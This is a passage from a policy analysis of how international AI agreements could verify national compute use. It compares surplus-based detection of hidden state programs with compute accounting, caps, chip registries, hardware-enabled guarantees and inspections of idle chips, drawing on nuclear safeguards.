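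Page's test works with 40 to 50 balances from a plant whose operation changes little. At one observation per quarter, collecting 40 for a country's AI industry would take ten years, during which several generations of chips and models would be replaced. China's AI capacity is also growing quickly. The official total rose by 595 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s a month, so a hidden program of that size could look like a month's ordinary growth. Official totals from two Chinese agencies for the end of June 2026 differ by more than twice a month's growth.

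A trend also cannot reveal a program that was already running when the series began, or one that grows at the same rate as civilian capacity. Conversely, an innocent change can look like a new program, for example if China's new monitoring system added older data centers to the official total.

Observers could instead flag only extreme surpluses. Raising the threshold from 2.2 to 4.7 would reduce false alarms to about one in 2,000. But observers would then have a 95% chance of detecting a program only if it used about 90% of the country's capacity, which would raise the ratio tenfold.

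A test with such a wide margin can work where declared demand is small. At a combined error of 0.47 and the original threshold, a hidden program has to be about 3.7 times as large as the country's normal use to be detected. A program of 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore be detectable in a country that normally needed fewer than about 27,000, or fewer than about 11,000 with the higher threshold. Iraq was a similar case, because its hospitals needed very little growth medium. But the observer would first have to rule out foreign customers, such as ByteDance in Malaysia, as the explanation for the surplus.

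### How a state could defeat the test

The calculations so far treat errors in declared demand as random. But a state with a hidden program writes its own declaration and has a reason to exaggerate. To conceal a program that uses half of its capacity, it has to declare twice its real demand, which brings the ratio back to 1. It could do this without inventing any users. If it claimed that a model ten times as large had processed the same number of tokens, it could declare ten times as much computing.

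A flagged surplus can be evidence that a country has no hidden program. Suppose that honest countries don't adjust their figures and trigger a false alarm 5% of the time, while countries with hidden programs exaggerate theirs enough to reduce their chance of a flag to 1%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2, so a flag would lower the probability that a country has a program from a prior of 5% to about 1%.

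Nuclear inspectors try to prevent operators from adjusting their figures in this way. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that neither the operator nor the state should normally see the IAEA's measurements before the operator submits its declaration. An operator who doesn't know the inspectors' results cannot easily choose numbers that match them. For AI computing, organizations such as Epoch AI publish their estimates, so a government can read what outsiders believe about its capacity before it declares its demand.

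False declarations are still risky, as Iraq found when its own figures for hospital use of growth medium contradicted its purchases. A government that exaggerated AI use would need plausible users, prices and models for years. However, hospital demand for growth medium was small and steady, while China's token use is growing rapidly, which would make a false figure much easier to hide.

During a glut, the government can hide a program without falsifying figures by taking over idle chips. If a fifth of China's 2.2 million H100-equivalents were idle, a program using 100,000 H100-equivalents would need less than a quarter of the idle capacity. The ratio of capacity to demand would not change, so even perfect measurements of both would not reveal the takeover.

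Nuclear accounts have a milder form of this weakness, because an operator can take a little material at a time. *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, by the Japanese antinuclear group CNIC, points out that the amount unaccounted for at a plant may be less than a bomb's worth in any one year but more than that over several years. CNIC also gives the Japanese government's reply that surveillance and seals supplement the accounts. In both cases, inspectors who had accepted an innocent explanation for an old discrepancy might attribute a later diversion to the same cause.

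### When rivalry produces both surpluses and programs

Rivalry between states may encourage both overbuilding and secret programs, so the two can occur together even if neither causes the other. The following invented example has 1,000 countries with strong rivals and 1,000 without. Within each group, countries with a surplus are no more likely to have a secret program than the others.

| Group | Countries with a surplus | Of these, with a program | Countries without a surplus | Of these, with a program |
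|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rivalry | 600 | 120 (20%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| Weak rivalry | 100 | 2 (2%) | 900 | 18 (2%) |
| All countries | 700 | 122 (17%) | 1,300 | 98 (8%) |

In the combined figures, a country with a surplus is more than twice as likely to have a program as one without. An observer who knows nothing about rivalry would therefore be right to treat a surplus as a warning, but it adds no information once the observer knows which group the country belongs to.

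Anyone estimating the chance that the United States or China has a secret program has probably already accounted for the well-known rivalry between them. Raising the estimate again because of surplus capacity may partly count that rivalry twice. Because only two countries are building on this scale, an observer cannot measure how much of the increase is double counting.

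## What an agreement can check instead of need

States that signed an agreement on AI could let inspectors into their data centers to compare what a set of chips did with what its owner says it did. As in plutonium accountancy, an honest owner's figures should match apart from measurement error, however much AI the country needs, so the inspectors would not have to estimate demand.

### Compute accounting

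Baker and colleagues describe this approach, *compute accounting*, in the most detail. Their working paper covers only large-scale use, meaning the work that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. They count chips because chips are specialized and bulky. Datasets and algorithms take up little space, and electricity has so many other uses that to account for it, inspectors would also have to examine the rest of the economy.

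The verifier could be a rival state or an international body. It would proceed as follows:

1. Owners declare every large cluster of chips, and users declare what they ran on it, including the models, data and code.
2. The verifier repeats random pieces of the declared work to test whether it really took place. Developers save snapshots of a model during training, so the verifier can start from one snapshot, redo the computation and see whether it leads to the next. The verifier also checks that the work obeys the agreement's rules.
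3. Sensors outside the chips, such as an electricity meter on each server's supply, record how long the chips were active.
4. The verifier compares this activity with the amount of work declared.
5. Inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers look for clusters that nobody declared.

To protect trade secrets, the tests of declared work would run on computers that both sides have secured and that release little more than a verdict.

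The comparison of totals can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose a hall holds 50,000 H100s. In a month of 730 hours they could run for 36.5 million chip-hours, but the meters show only 20 million hours of activity. The company declares a training run of 2.6 × 10^25 operations. An H100 can perform about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour at 16-bit precision, and the verifier assumes that good software achieves 40% of that:

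chip-hours explained = 2.6 × 10^25 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.40) = 18.1 million

The declared run accounts for 90% of the activity, leaving 1.9 million chip-hours unexplained, which equals about 2,700 chips running all month. The comparison excludes the 16.5 million idle chip-hours, so a company that built far too much capacity can pass as easily as one whose chips are always busy.

The weak point is the assumed efficiency. If the company's software had reached only 30% efficiency, the same honest run would have taken 24.1 million chip-hours, and a quarter of the activity would look unexplained. At the 11% reported for xAI's clusters, an honest declaration would account for little more than a quarter of the activity. This kind of false alarm comes from poor engineering rather than speculative building. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help inefficient operators improve, though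 they acknowledge the political drawback of transferring technology, possibly to a rival.

Baker and colleagues offer two other ways to compare the totals. In the first, the verifier estimates the number of operations from the power the chips draw. This should work better when chips are waiting for data, since waiting chips draw less power than calculating ones. But the energy needed per operation varies with the type of work, the cooling and the wear on the chip. Chips also repeat some calculations during training because that can be faster than storing the results, so they may perform more operations than the job requires. In the second, the verifier compares the pattern of power use or data traffic over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. Baker and colleagues leave open whether a cheater could imitate the expected pattern.

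How much unexplained activity an agreement can allow depends on its rules. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations. A run of that size takes about 0.7 million chip-hours at 40% efficiency, so the unexplained activity in the example could include two such runs. A thousand chips could complete one in a month, so it is too small to count as large-scale use under Baker and colleagues' definition.

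Errors at individual sites may partly cancel in a national total. Suppose the 52 Chinese sites with more than 10,000 AI chips held all the country's capacity in equal shares, and that the accounts at each had an independent error of 10%. The national error would be 10% ÷ √52, or 1.4%, which is precise enough to detect a program of 100,000 H100-equivalents. However, many sites use similar chips and software, so one wrong assumption about efficiency could affect them all. If every site had the same error, the national error would remain 10%, and the smallest detectable program would be about 620,000 H100-equivalents.

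AI chips can also run physics simulations and other scientific work. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to other types of chip, repeating random pieces of it, or showing it openly to inspectors if it is not sensitive. They also recommend supplementary "sanity checks" on whether a declared use makes sense. For example, an AI company that claimed to have used $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations would arouse suspicion. Such a check is again a judgment about need, but it concerns one company's declared work rather than a whole country's demand.

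Much of the equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues say that engineers still have to design suitable sensors, or find them among existing products, and develop tamper-proof enclosures for servers. Nobody has a reliable method for predicting how efficiently a given cluster should run a given job. Researchers have done only limited experiments on detecting falsified training records. The most precise version could require a sensor for every AI chip, or millions of sensors. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical checks until there is substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

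*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds that international proposals depend on mechanisms that are not yet good enough for governments to rely on. A working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, proposes a design meant to avoid the wait for new chips. Simple devices would copy the traffic between servers and give the verifier only a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The verifier could later demand random samples of the original data and check them against the fingerprints. The goal is to install the system within weeks or months, at less than a tenth of the cost of the monitored hardware, but it has not yet been built.

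### Caps and registries

A numerical cap on the computing capacity each party may own requires less information, because the verifier has to know how many chips each party has but not what they do. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier then only has to check declarations of ownership and search for undeclared clusters.

Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would prohibit computing above a certain speed. Miotti and colleagues would set the limit at 10^19 operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would set it at 10^20, or about 100,000 H100s. Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 chips, would exceed both limits.

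Speculative building cannot mislead a verifier who is enforcing a cap, but a company that builds past the cap violates the agreement, whatever its reasons. Governments would probably defend their preferred caps by citing their needs, as Iran did with its reactor at Bushehr, so the argument over need would take place mainly during the negotiations. That argument could return as algorithms improved, because a fixed number of chips would allow more capable models each year.

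A registry records where chips are and who owns them, without limiting their number. It requires production and sales records, and inspections to confirm that a sample of the chips is where the owners say. New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Idle chips are registered like any others, so a surplus causes no confusion. But a registry does not show how the chips are used. When Anthropic leased Colossus 1, the chips' location and owner did not change, so their registry entries would have stayed the same.

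Caps, registries and compute accounting all fail if a party can hide a large site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because such sites need cooling equipment that is unusual for buildings of their size. The evidence for this limit comes from a single image-recognition project, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. If a state actively conceals a site, they cannot rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A good registry does not make up for a poor search, because a violator can choose the route least likely to be discovered.

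The draft treaty is stricter. It requires any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility, so even a small speculative builder would have inspectors on site.

### Guarantees built into chips

Another approach is to place a small processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe this design in *Part III* of a series on *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (flexHEGs). The guarantee processor can prove what the chip has done and commit it to following certain rules in the future. Because it measures the chip's own work, the verifier needs less access to the data center but much more access to the design and manufacture of the device.

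Rival states would have to trust the same hardware. They could design it together, or each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors would also watch the factories and test a random sample of finished devices. Testing one device in a thousand would give them a 63% chance of catching at least one compromised device if the batch contained 1,000 of them, and less than a 10% chance if it contained 100.

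A working guarantee restricts a chip whether it is busy or idle, and would still restrict it if a government took it over. Speculative surplus would therefore matter little if every chip had a guarantee, but companies have already built a surplus without them. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could stockpile chips without guarantees and use them for prohibited training, so they propose registering and tracking these chips. The stock of such chips grows as companies buy more of them before an agreement begins.

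Replacing existing chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million of the world's advanced AI chips would cost about $600 billion. The new chips might not be secure either. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification, and that manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in finished hardware.

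### Idle chips

How quickly a government could put an innocent surplus to secret use depends on the number of chips and on what the agreement prohibits. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations for a training run is the lowest among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10^25. Aguirre proposes 10^27, as do Miotti and colleagues. The table shows how long idle H100s would take to reach each limit at 40% efficiency.

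| Limit on a training run | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^27 operations | 8 years | 9.5 months |

Preparing the data and software would take longer than the shortest of these times, but a government could do that in advance. Even if the builder never intended a prohibited run, someone else may be using the chips by the time one begins. An agreement with a low limit would therefore have to control idle chips even if everyone accepted that the surplus was a commercial mistake.

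It is easier to confirm that a chip is idle than to work out what a busy chip is doing. The verifier does not need to know the chip's efficiency or inspect confidential work. Where other checks cannot give enough assurance, the draft treaty provides for switching the hardware off and continuously verifying that it stays off, a provision Koopmanschap and Barten endorse. With the chips gathered in monitored facilities, an operator could cut the power to a whole site from a single point.

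Power readings are the simplest evidence. They work best if the idle chips have a separate supply, because any reading above zero then needs an explanation. A single meter for a partly used site is much less informative. If the site draws 130 megawatts, a 1% meter error is 1.3 megawatts, enough to run about 1,000 H100s. Inspectors would also have to make sure that no unmetered power reached the building.

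Seals on servers or power connections can reveal tampering. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes seals as a useful extra layer but says it is doubtful that they can soon provide full assurance against a highly capable state. The system it describes therefore relies on guards, cameras and control over who enters. An inspector who visited once a month would find a broken seal, but by then 100,000 H100s could have completed a training run of 10^24 operations, which would take them an afternoon and evening. The resulting model would fit on a few storage devices, and resealing the chips would not recover it.

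Removing the chips gives more time to respond than sealing them, since someone would have to bring them back and reinstall them. Inspectors could count the chips as they enter a guarded store or watch their destruction. But removal costs the owner more, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that chips are vulnerable to diversion in transit.

None of these methods has been proven reliable against a rival state. Koopmanschap and Barten expect complete shutdown to work even if other monitoring fails, but they assume that the parties carry it out successfully. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or whether commercial and legal objections would prevent it.

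A market collapse would make the problem larger. The glut is still a prediction, so we can only infer what a collapse would make available to governments. Companies that had borrowed heavily might have to sell chips cheaply or surrender whole sites to their creditors. A government could buy the equipment, take over the leases or rescue a failing company in return for control. None of this would require imports or construction, so customs records and satellite images might show nothing unusual. The government could also have an honest public reason, such as protecting lenders or preserving a domestic industry, and decide only later to use the chips in secret.

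Surplus chips would soon lose much of their value, but the buildings would last longer, and a government could fill them with newer chips. Bankruptcy sales could also spread chips among many small buyers, which would make a registry harder to maintain.

However, a glut would make it cheaper to take chips out of use. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour per chip, sealing 100,000 rented H100s would cost their owner about $200 million a month in lost revenue. Sealing chips that have no customers costs almost nothing, although an indebted owner hoping to sell them might still resist.

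### Surplus as a reason to ask questions

An agreement could still use an apparent surplus of computing capacity over demand, but only as a trigger for inspections or interviews. Observers would still have to estimate both capacity and demand, and those estimates would contain errors. Inspectors would then need access to the sites, staff and records behind the surplus. Speculative building would still cause false alarms, because every country that overbuilt would attract attention, but it need not mislead inspectors, who can examine what the chips have been doing.

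The argument for this arrangement is that asking a question takes little effort and the answer can be informative, as it was when inspectors asked about Iraq's growth media. An honest company with too many chips should be able to produce its business plan, its correspondence with lost customers and months of low power readings. A false explanation would be harder to maintain because large AI projects involve so many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these figures probably leave out data center staff.

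Baker and colleagues also describe how a verifier could respond to ambiguous evidence without immediately accusing anyone. It could first ask for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If doubts remained, it could investigate the site more closely and then ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, it could demand a temporary shutdown or impose a partial penalty.

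Critics can reply that even a polite question is an accusation when it comes from a rival. If innocent surpluses are common, more than nine out of ten flags could point to countries with no program. A government might also refuse an inspection to protect military or commercial secrets. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume that such a refusal indicates a violation, as happens in nuclear nonproliferation. A surplus that was almost worthless as evidence could then lead to a serious charge. A state could also use a rival's surplus as a pretext for looking inside its data centers.

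*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a similar warning against escalating on ambiguous technical signs. False alarms will soon destroy an agreement if the verifier treats every anomaly as a deliberate violation, but the agreement will not deter cheating if the accused party can dismiss them all as malfunctions. The draft therefore calls for tests to identify common false alarms in advance, and for an agreed investigation procedure that ends by attributing the anomaly to either error or malice. That procedure is not yet specified, and the draft includes a request for suggestions. Attribution is harder for a national surplus than for a faulty sensor, because the surplus may have no single cause.

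Routine inspections avoid much of this problem. A team that visited one site a week could see all 52 of China's largest AI sites in a year, without anyone estimating how much computing China needs. A visit would imply no suspicion, because every large site would receive one. Baker and colleagues apply the same idea to whistleblowers. They propose that relevant employees regularly visit an office secured by the verifier, so that the employer cannot tell which of them has reported something.

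A surplus could still influence which sites inspectors visit first. If inspectors found a hall of idle chips, they could ask the owner to switch it off under supervision while they checked its records. Baker and colleagues warn that such precautionary pauses could be expensive, but pausing chips that have no customers costs little. An honest owner could accept a pause without proving that the country needed the hall.
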